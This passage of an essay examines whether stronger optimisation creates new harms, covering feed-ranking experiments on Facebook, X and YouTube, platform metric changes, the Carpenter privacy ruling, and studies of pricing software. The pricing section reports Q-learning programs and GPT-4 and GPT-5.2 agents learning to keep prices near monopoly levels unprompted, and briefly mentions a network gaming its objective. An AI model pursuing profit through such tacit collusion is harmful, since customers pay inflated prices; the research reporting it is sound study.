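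The emergency changes probably don't explain the whole difference between the feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources made up about 2.6 per cent of the ranked feed and 4.4 per cent of the chronological one. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 3.4 per cent without them, which is still lower than the chronological feed's share. This calculation is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

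The dispute shows that Facebook's ranking combined predicted engagement with safeguards. The experiment removed both at once, so any harm from the optimisation and any benefit from the safeguards could have partly cancelled out in the results. Some Facebook employees say the company later withdrew the emergency measures for the sake of growth.

Two companion experiments changed the content of Facebook feeds without removing the ranking. One removed reshared posts. This cut political news by more than half, and people knew less about the news as a result, but polarisation did not change significantly. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from sources that shared the user's politics. Such posts had made up half of what the median user saw. Attitudes again stayed the same, as did time spent on Facebook. People interacted at a higher rate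 with the like-minded posts that remained, which suggests some of the demand for such posts came from users themselves.

### Switching the ranking on

Nearly everyone in the 2020 experiment had used a ranked feed for years. If ranking changes people mostly when they first start using it, switching it off later would show little of its effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) because X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so random assignment switched some people in each group to the other feed.

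| Percentage of users | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

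Switching the ranking on moved people's views on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, which could easily be chance, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a shift back as large as the first. Neither change affected people's party loyalty or their dislike of the other party.

The most likely reason for the asymmetry is that the ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, whom they then followed. People who later return to the chronological feed still follow those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. This is the kind of feedback loop assumed in earlier simulations, but observed in real users.

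The result has weaknesses. It depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed and may react differently from people who never changed the default. Most participants self-reported whether they had kept to their assigned feed. The change in views came mainly from Republicans and independents.

It isn't clear that optimising for engagement caused the conservative tilt. X's owner, Elon Musk, has political preferences of his own, and the company could have built them into the ranking. But an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Musk bought the company. If the tilt came from the owner, it is an old harm, because press barons have long used their papers this way. If it came from the pursuit of engagement, nobody chose it, and it would be the sort of accidental persuasion that Katja Grace worried about. Even then, it would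 affect readers much as a partisan newspaper does, so the experiment is better evidence that optimisation worsens an old harm than that it causes a new kind.

The same data don't support the simple claim that personalised feeds seal everyone in a bubble, though they do suggest that ranking left users with less professional news in common. The median post in the ranked feeds had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feeds. Posts with that many likes have had large audiences, so ranking may give people more in common. Ranking also showed Democrats more conservative content, which rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent of the political posts in their feeds. But it reduced posts from news organisations from 27 to 11 per cent of all posts, and increased the share from political activists. Ranking on Facebook in 2020 also showed users fewer posts from sources with politically mixed audiences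 than chronological order did.

### Changing the posts directly

Another approach is to leave the platform's ranking alone and alter its results. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Science*, reports an experiment that did this on X during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers wrote a browser extension that used a language model to find political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

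The experiment lasted ten days, and the feeds changed only in the last seven. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in a test that moved hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 were in a test that added more of them near the top. Roughly half of each group kept an unaltered feed for comparison. People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 while people were reading, but these emotional effects had gone by the end of the experiment.

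This is convincing evidence that the choice of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. But the extension varied hostility directly, not the effort put into increasing engagement, so the experiment didn't test optimisation. To attribute the effect to optimisation, we also need to know that engagement ranking favours hostile posts, as the audit of Twitter suggests. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, however, people engaged more with political posts than with others, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Ranking might therefore increase hostility mostly by showing people more political posts.

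The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent, and infer that any effect on engagement would be small, but the data don't rule out a larger one. Among people who saw more hostile posts, 1.07 per cent of posts led to a repost, compared with 0.52 per cent in the comparison group. A difference that large could matter to a platform, though in this sample it could have arisen by chance.

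Hostile writing makes readers hostile in any medium, so the change in feelings is an increase in an old harm. People who believe that YouTube leads viewers step by step into extremism have the most reason to expect a new kind. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in four experiments with 8,883 people on a website that resembled YouTube.

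In three of the experiments, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some people got recommendations split evenly between the two sides, while others got three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. For example, they raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points. But they rarely changed opinions. The two significant exceptions, both in one experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

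Liu and colleagues also looked for rabbit holes in YouTube's real recommendations on these subjects and found that extreme videos led to recommendations for slightly more moderate ones. They then built artificial sequences of videos that became steadily more extreme, but these had no substantial effect on opinions either.

The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, which is long for a laboratory test of persuasion but short compared with habitual YouTube use. The smallest average shift the design could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. If 2 per cent of viewers had moved halfway across the scale and everyone else had stayed put, the average would have moved by only 0.01, which the experiments would probably have missed. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups. The website also followed a fixed rule and did not learn what kept each person watching.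 The results are therefore strong evidence that slanted recommendations don't quickly radicalise the average viewer, but weak evidence about what a personalised optimiser does to a few people over several years.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Put side by side, the studies contradict each other less than their headlines do, because they changed different things for different lengths of time.

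| Study | What differed between the feeds | Exposure | Type of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Engagement ranking or chronological order | About 20 tweets | More anger (old); political tweets that users want less (possibly new) |
| Epstein and colleagues | Posts that ranking pushed up or down | One snapshot | Poorer fit with users' values (possibly new) |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off | 3 months | More time spent with ranking (old); no effect on attitudes |
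| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | Shift in opinions when switched on (old); no effect on polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | 7 days | Colder feelings towards opponents (old) |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted or balanced recommendations | 23 minutes | Almost no effect on opinions |

A study's findings depend as much on the outcomes it measures as on the exposure it tests. Views on a recent event are easier to change than party loyalty, which people may have held for decades. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking affected views on recent events but not party loyalty. If they had asked only about party loyalty and polarisation, as many earlier researchers did, they would have reported that the ranking has no political effect. Milli and colleagues measured people's momentary feelings after reading a tweet, which are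 even easier to change.

The treatments also differed in strength. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91 per cent of hostile posts and warmed people's feelings by 2.1 degrees. In the 2020 experiment, chronological order cut uncivil posts on Facebook by 43 per cent. If incivility were much the same as hostility, and the effect on feelings were proportional to the share of posts removed, that cut would have warmed feelings by about one degree. But chronological order also brought more political content and more untrustworthy sources, which could have offset some of the warming. So it isn't surprising that only Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on polarisation.

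Another difficulty is that the optimiser keeps learning during an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a platform that served the average user about 400 videos a day. The researchers altered at most one of these a day, yet total use rose by about 2 per cent and use at night by nearly 15 per cent during the week of the intervention. Some of the increase in engagement lasted for weeks afterwards. The researchers attribute these effects to the recommender adapting to the intervention, which spread the change to recommendations that nobody had altered. In such experiments, people's feeds may change in ways the researchers did not intend.

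The most serious limit of nearly all these experiments is that they compare people whose feeds were changed with others in the same society, so they miss harms that reach both groups. Suppose ranking has made politicians nastier, which has made everyone five degrees colder towards the other party, and each person's own ranked feed adds one more degree. An experiment that switched off ranking for a thousand people would find only the one degree and miss the other five, because both groups would still hear the same politicians.

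*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials rest on assumptions that social media can easily violate, especially for effects on a whole society. It recommends combining trials with observation, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in their own trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Its five replacement rankings reduced polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations over six months. They expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect, because users would share less hostile material and writers would adapt to the new ranking.

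This argument weakens the null results, but it isn't evidence of harm. Society-wide effects could also be smaller than people fear, or could have causes other than ranking. Critics who say that experiments miss the real damage need some other way of detecting it.

### Networks of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg created a small artificial social network in which every user was a language model that could post, repost and follow others. The network developed problems much like those of real platforms, including partisan clusters and a few accounts with most of the influence, even though no software ranked posts by each user's predicted engagement. If real networks behave the same way, some of the harm that people attribute to optimisation comes from letting people share posts and choose whom to follow.

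However, language models may be poor substitutes for people. They learned from text that includes a great deal of social media, so they may reproduce habits that people acquired on platforms that rank posts. Milli and colleagues used a language model only to check their participants' ratings of tweets, and warn that such models have their own biases and may not respond as the human population does.

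Simulated users can also behave very differently from real ones. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), simulated users of an unaltered feed engaged with 85 per cent of the posts in the top position and only 0.7 per cent of those in the eleventh position or lower. The steep decline is plausible, since real users also pay most attention to whatever comes first, but they engage with very little of what platforms recommend to them. A simulation in which users engage with so many of the top posts could greatly exaggerate the effect of changing the order.

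*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a simulation without language models to estimate what would happen if everyone on a network switched to a chronological feed. It models which leading accounts users retweet. In the simulation, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rose in about a third of the months. Users also spread their retweets more evenly among the accounts they already followed, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favoured.

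A trial on separate individuals would struggle to detect that concentration of attention, because an account's audience depends on everyone's feed at once. It is probably more an old harm than a new one, since newspapers and television also made a few voices famous. In the model, users see only accounts they have retweeted before, so they cannot discover new ones, and discovering new accounts seems to be what changed people's views on X.

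## What else changed besides the optimiser

Researchers can switch off a feed's ranking and leave the rest of the platform as it was, but they cannot isolate optimisation this way when they compare the television of 1990 with today's feeds. Over that period, software became far better at holding attention, and much else changed too. Any of those other changes might have caused the harm that critics blame on optimisation.

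The critics also assume that the goal stayed the same while the methods improved. The business goal did stay roughly the same, since YouTube and Facebook make most of their money from advertising, as commercial television did. But both companies changed the objective they optimised for by changing their metrics, partly because the old metrics had caused problems.

### YouTube's three metrics

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same page of the most popular ones. By early 2011, when the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over search and recommendations, the team cared above all about views. Business Insider reports that views surged when engineers applied machine learning to the recommendations and set it to maximise clicks. This looked like a success until the team noticed that people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing them. YouTube's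 own example is a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights and keeps clicking on videos that turn out to show somebody in a bedroom talking about the match, with each click counted as a view.

This is probably the closest thing to a clean comparison in the history of feeds. The team was already pursuing views, the software got much better at producing them, and views became a worse measure of what viewers wanted. But the account comes from the people who replaced the metric, and they had reason to make the old one look bad. Nobody seems to have published figures on how satisfied viewers were before and after.

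YouTube switched to optimising for watch time in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, and viewing time rose. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* says the company made the change because longer viewing suggests happier viewers and brings video makers more revenue. The company later set a target of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction* reports that Goodrow was asked about this target at the Los Angeles trial in 2026 and denied that YouTube is designed to maximise time.

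Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes stay up late watching things they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. A model predicts ratings for viewers who don't answer. The Mozilla Foundation disputes how much this changed, and argues that the platform still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube doesn't fully trust satisfaction as a measure either. Someone may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so YouTube has such content judged by human evaluators, whose verdict overrides the score.

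When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, a result that is awkward for critics. Those videos were apparently bad for both viewers and watch time, so a better optimiser of watch time would have shown fewer of them.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

By 2015, Facebook was already counting more than clicks. *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos* (Wang and Zhuo, 2015) noted that the ranking considered how long people spent on each story. Comments, likes and reshares then declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

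In January 2018 the company announced a new aim. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, promised to favour posts that people would want to discuss with their friends. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a sacrifice for the sake of users' well-being, and expected time on the site to fall. The company called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff put together the first version in little more than a month, with the help of surveys of over 69,000 people in five countries. The points for the first half of 2018 were these:

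| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare of some substance | 30 |

A comment counted as substantive if it contained at least about five different words. Facebook could then multiply the points according to how close the two people were, for example by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If likes from friends count in full, a hundred of them score 100, while twelve short comments from strangers score 108. The formula could not distinguish a conversation from a quarrel. Many users in the surveys also put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned the maximum.

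*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the best account of what followed, based on internal documents reviewed for the *Wall Street Journal*. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

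These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for how they behave. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that figure covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have raised tempers however Facebook ranked posts. Still, parties in several countries described the same pressure, and Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion.

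MSI probably didn't cause the cut of 50 million hours a day that Facebook cited in its reply to *The Social Dilemma*. In its results statement of 31 January 2018, Facebook (2018) dated the reduction to the previous quarter, before it announced MSI, and mentioned a cut in viral videos. SiliconANGLE (2018) puts the loss at about 5 per cent of use, or a little over two minutes a day for each daily user. Reports conflict on how MSI itself affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, while Metz, citing an internal note, writes that time spent looking at the News Feed rose during 2018. Both could be true, because the News Feed is only part of Facebook.

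The company gave up some use in late 2017, yet its advertising revenue that quarter was still 48 per cent higher than a year before, so revenue evidently does not depend only on time spent. At the Los Angeles trial, Zuckerberg called it a misconception that more time spent is always better for the business, according to WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers some support, reporting that extra notifications increased engagement on Facebook at first but reduced it over a year. However, *Mark Zuckerberg testifies for the first time ever on social media* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) describes an internal document from 2022 that projected average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said these were expectations, not goals.

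### Whether the metric or the optimiser was at fault

If the complaints about MSI are right, a change of objective set off the harm, not simply more optimisation. A later adjustment supports this reading. MSI had included a bonus for posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the role of that bonus for civic and health posts, which changed the software's target slightly but left it as powerful as before. Early tests had found that this reduced the spread of false content.

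Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending this one to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the extension but not to launch it if it reduced MSI by much. The company had introduced MSI for the sake of users' well-being, and it was now a reason to turn down a change meant to protect them.

The strength of the optimiser also mattered. Facebook's hand-set formula of 2010 could put photos above text, but it couldn't pick out the one post about immigration that would start an argument among a particular person's acquaintances. Learned predictions make it possible to at least attempt this. The weights determine what a feed promotes, and better predictions let it find more of what the weights reward. With a crude formula, bad weights would probably have given the Polish party much less reason to change its posts.

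Facebook had trouble fixing its feed ranking. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5, and it later cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, but it kept a high weight on comments. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that this may also have backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments.

### Six other suspects

Facebook's user base also grew, reaching 2.13 billion monthly users at the end of 2017, 14 per cent more than a year earlier. Researchers could test whether size does more than add victims by comparing the harm per user in small and large communities with the same ranking. Size is a poor explanation of the Polish party's behaviour, because the user base grew gradually and the party's team blamed one particular change.

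*Speed.* Early Facebook and Twitter had no reshare button. Adding one let posts spread from person to person within hours. Twitter had the button for years before it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, so engagement ranking can't have caused the viral rumours that spread there before then. Sharing can also produce abrupt changes without an optimiser. In a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, making a post 10 per cent less likely to be seen hardly affected its reach, but making it 20 per cent less likely cut its reach tenfold. Suppose each person who sees a post passes it on to 1.2 others. A 10 per cent cut lowers that number to 1.08, so the post keeps spreading, but a 20 per cent cut lowers it to 0.96, so the post dies out. A platform could test the effect of speed separately from that of ranking by delaying reshares by an hour across whole regions and leaving the ranking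 unchanged.

Anyone can now publish to the world for free, and some of what people publish is bound to be false or cruel. Wiblin and Harris mention historians' view that the printing press probably helped to bring about Europe's religious wars, when no software chose which pamphlets people read. YouTube says that far more videos claim the Earth is flat than that it is round, but that the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. If so, uploaders are responsible for the supply, and the ranking doesn't make it worse. To separate the effects of publishing and ranking, researchers could compare a service with strong recommendations and a professional catalogue, such as Netflix, with an unranked forum that is open to everyone. Harms that appear only on the forum come from open publishing.

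Endless feeds also removed stopping points such as a newspaper's last page. Researchers could quite easily test the effects of this change and of ranking by giving each person a feed that is either ranked or chronological, and either endless or divided into pages. Suppose ranking alone adds 10 minutes a day, endless scrolling alone adds 10, and the two together add 40. Half of the increase would then come from the interaction between them. An interaction is likely, because a feed that moves to the next item with each swipe also collects more data. By the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years supplies records on more than half a million videos.

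*Market concentration.* A company without serious rivals can let its product get worse and still keep its users. *Spinning off Instagram, the decline of 'friending' and other takeaways* (Duffy, Bacon and colleagues, 2025) reports that America's Federal Trade Commission has accused Meta of building a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and that Meta says it competes with TikTok and YouTube. If concentration were the main problem, feeds should have become gentler when a strong rival arrived. TikTok's rise seems to have had the opposite effect on Instagram, whose head set himself a "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Concentration did matter in another way, because one company's choice of weights affected politics in Poland, Spain, Taiwan and India at about the same time.

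*The absence of broadcasting rules.* British broadcasters have to report the news with due impartiality, but feeds do not. American cable news has no such duty either, but it sends all its viewers the same programmes. If its regular viewers grow as hostile to their opponents as heavy users of feeds do, after allowing for who chooses to watch, the missing rules explain more than the ranking does. However, controlling a medium does not guarantee that it is safe. Wiblin and Harris also recall that radio helped Hitler and Stalin stay in power because nobody else was allowed to use it.

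Several of these causes also strengthen the optimiser or make it necessary. By 2016, before Instagram began ranking its feed, users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in it. More users and cheaper publishing had produced more posts than anyone could read, so the platform needed some way to choose which ones to show.

### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Even if critics could show that ranking did most of the damage, a defender might still say that ranking is only more of what editors always did. The same reasoning appears in an ancient Greek puzzle, where adding one grain never turns a few grains of sand into a heap, so there seem to be no heaps. The reasoning fails because two things can differ even when the boundary between them is blurred. A heap can block a road, even though nobody can say which grain made the difference. Whether more ranking causes a new kind of harm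 depends on whether people relied on something that worked only while there was little of it.

The US Supreme Court decided a question of this sort in *Carpenter v. United States*. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of a series of armed robberies and obtained phone company records that placed his phone within two miles of each one. It used court orders that require less evidence than a warrant. *The Supreme Court Rules in Carpenter v. United States* (McCubbin, 2018) sets out the reasoning on both sides. Police may follow a suspect through the streets without a warrant, and the Court had held that people lose their claim to privacy in records they hand to a business, such as a bank. On that view, obtaining phone records is just an efficient way of doing something lawful.

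The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the phone companies' records were "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled", and went back as far as five years. Police could therefore trace a person's movements from before they had any reason to suspect that person. Dechert's *Privacy of Cell Location Data* highlights Roberts's contrast between the companies and a nosy neighbour.

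If following one person round the clock takes four officers working in shifts, a force with 400 officers to spare can follow a hundred people. Everyone else is safe from being followed, though no law guarantees this. Records that cover every phone user remove that protection, even if an officer on the street could have noted any single fact in them. This counts as the failure of an old safeguard under the tests used for side effects.

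Justice Anthony Kennedy, one of four dissenters, called the majority's distinction "illogical". He argued that phone location records belonged to the companies, just as bank records belong to banks. He also argued that what people buy and whom they call can be as revealing as where they go. He added that the records in this case could only place a phone within an area of about a dozen to several hundred city blocks, and he warned against making rules for a technology before its role in society was clear.

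Kennedy's point about consistency is a good one, though it could equally be a reason to protect bank records better. His point about precision was likely to weaken as the technology improved. The majority's harder problem is deciding how much data requires a warrant. Roberts held that seven days of records did and declined to say whether fewer would. In June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned a request to Google for data about phones near a certain place. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the data covered only a few hours. Justice Samuel Alito, joined on this point by Justice Barrett, replied that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).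 A few hours isn't much, so the quantity of data about one person can't be the whole difference. It may matter more that the records exist for nearly everyone before anybody has decided to look.

*Carpenter* is a good answer to the view that a more efficient version of an accepted practice must be as acceptable as the original. But it supports the rival explanations as much as it supports critics of optimisation. The phone companies kept their records for business reasons, and no optimiser was trying to track people better. Cost had limited surveillance, and that limit disappeared when surveillance became cheap. Similarly, the cost of a printing press limited publishing until publishing became cheap.

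### How much of the critics' case survives

New users, faster phones and missing regulations played no part in the laboratory results. The larger network that learned to park cars on a slip road had the same objective as the smaller one. So these rival causes don't weaken the general claim that stronger optimisation can cause new kinds of harm.

Critics can't attribute the whole change in politics or mental health since 2010 to social media ranking, because too much else happened in those years and experiments on ranking haven't found effects that large. YouTube's use of clicks is still a fairly good example of a proxy failing under a stronger optimiser, though the company noticed and replaced the metric. The problems with Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric came from the combination of poor weights and a ranking system powerful enough to make them matter.

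Joint effects also make it pointless to ask what percentage of the harm is due to optimisation. If better weights would have prevented most of the damage, and a weaker ranking would also have prevented most of it, then each was responsible for most of it. The Polish party's team had much the same voters, phones and laws in 2018 as in 2017. If the team's account is right, its messaging turned negative because the ranking had begun to reward attacks and reached too many voters for the party to ignore.

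## Evidence from pricing software, fishing and farming

Facebook and YouTube kept changing what their feeds maximised, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of optimising harder. By contrast, sellers have always wanted profit, fishing crews a bigger catch and farmers a better harvest. The changes in these trades have mostly been in their methods.

### How software can keep prices high without an agreement

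Suppose two kiosks sell ice cream on the same beach and set their prices every morning. Each earns 10 a day if both charge a high price and 6 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2. On any single day the low price pays better whatever the rival does, so competition should lead both to charge it and earn 6.

That changes once each seller expects a response. A kiosk that cuts its price gains 5 that day, but if its rival then matches the cut for two days, the kiosk loses 4 on each of those days. A seller who looks further ahead than tomorrow will therefore leave the price high. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, because the sellers behave like a cartel without agreeing to anything. It depends on rivals responding quickly. If the rival takes a week to notice, the price-cutter gains 35 before losing anything, and cutting pays again.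 Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes most of that gain.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software would discover such a strategy by itself. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table with a row for every combination of the two sellers' last prices (225 of them) and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. Each entry, Q, was a running estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program updated one entry:

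new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much the future counts. In the main experiments, δ was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. They could not communicate and had no information about how customers behaved.

Pairs of programs earned profits between 70 and 90 on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 100 is a monopolist's profit. Groups of three reached 64 and groups of four reached 56. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price from its usual 1.78, its rival dropped its own price to about 1.54 in the next round, and both prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced that program's long-run profit in more than 95 per cent of cases.

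Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't respond to a price cut, charged only a little above the competitive level. One round of memory was enough to raise prices a great deal. The objective was the same with and without memory, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of memory. Making the programs short-sighted also lowered prices, but that changes the objective.

The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would mean several years even if each round lasted only a few minutes.

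### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change immediately to a public database, so the software can track rivals' prices closely.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in several aspects of a station's pricing at about the same time, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to competitors. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so they based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

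According to a summary by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov 2023), about 20 per cent of stations adopted the software, and adoption raised their margins by roughly 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 per cent if all of them adopted it, but did not rise if only some did. Margins also did not rise at stations without local competitors.

This pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasts alone, since those would also benefit a station without competitors. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software, which fits slow learning. The increase in that draft was 3.2 cents a litre, or about €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

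The data do not show whether competing stations bought the same program. If they did, their shared supplier may have aligned their prices, which is a different mechanism from separate programs learning to avoid price cuts.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need years of practice in a market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see recent prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

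Prices rose well above the competitive level within those 300 rounds. Agents whose instructions repeated that profit was the priority earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To test whether fear of a price war played a part, the researchers replaced agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agents then raised their prices by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's mark-up.

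A later test gave the profit-focused instructions to GPT-5.2, a far more capable model. Its average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, but its profits were only about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Prices were therefore still high after two years of progress in AI, but the stronger model did not collude more successfully than GPT-4.

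How a company sets up its pricing agent strongly affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their plans every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

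### The case that such collusion is fragile

Some evidence suggests that pricing programs collude because they are poor optimisers. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the Q-learning experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same drop and recovery after a forced price cut. But a forced price *rise* set off the same reaction, even though a rival would have little reason to punish it. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to their usual pattern from every possible starting point, so we can infer little from the recovery about why the rival reacted.

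They then froze the programs and calculated the best possible response to each one, which raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The price cut in the original test doesn't pay, but a cleverer series of prices does. The programs had never found that series, though a stronger optimiser would have. But this calculation holds the rival's behaviour fixed, and a rival that kept learning might retaliate in new ways.

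Bichler and colleagues' results with ordinary learning programs support the same conclusion. They paired seven such programs in every combination, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended at competitive prices. Pairs that could work out what every other price would have earned reached competitive prices faster, within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from the results of their own choices typically needed about 600,000. The seven programs did not include Q-learning, which Calvano and colleagues had found kept prices high even for identical products.

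Software can also keep prices high by mistake. Suppose two sellers happen to raise their prices together and each loses 5 per cent of its customers, although either would have lost 30 per cent by raising its price alone. A program that ignores the rival's price will estimate that customers hardly respond to price changes, and will raise its own price again. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that simple systems that estimate demand and then pick the most profitable price can reach high prices without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) suggests that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

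Collusion also weakens when the partners change. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that were no longer learning with partners they had not trained with, and four-fifths of the price increase disappeared. Calvano and colleagues saw a similar collapse, but when they let the programs keep learning, most of the extra profit came back in less than a tenth of the original training time. With language models, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between agents generally weaken collusion. Differences in model size can strengthen it, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. Most of this research covers markets with only two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, and collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers.

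These objections weaken the claim that better optimisation leads to a cartel strategy. But customers pay the high price whether it results from such a strategy or from a software error. The objections also can't explain the rise in German margins, which happened in a real market where people could have switched the software off.

### A law that looks for agreements

Sellers formed cartels to raise prices long before computers. If anything here is new in kind, it is the failure of competition law as a safeguard. Competition law mostly forbids agreements between rivals, so a seller who watches a competitor's prices and decides not to undercut them normally breaks no law. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a seller who independently adopts pricing software also normally breaks no law.

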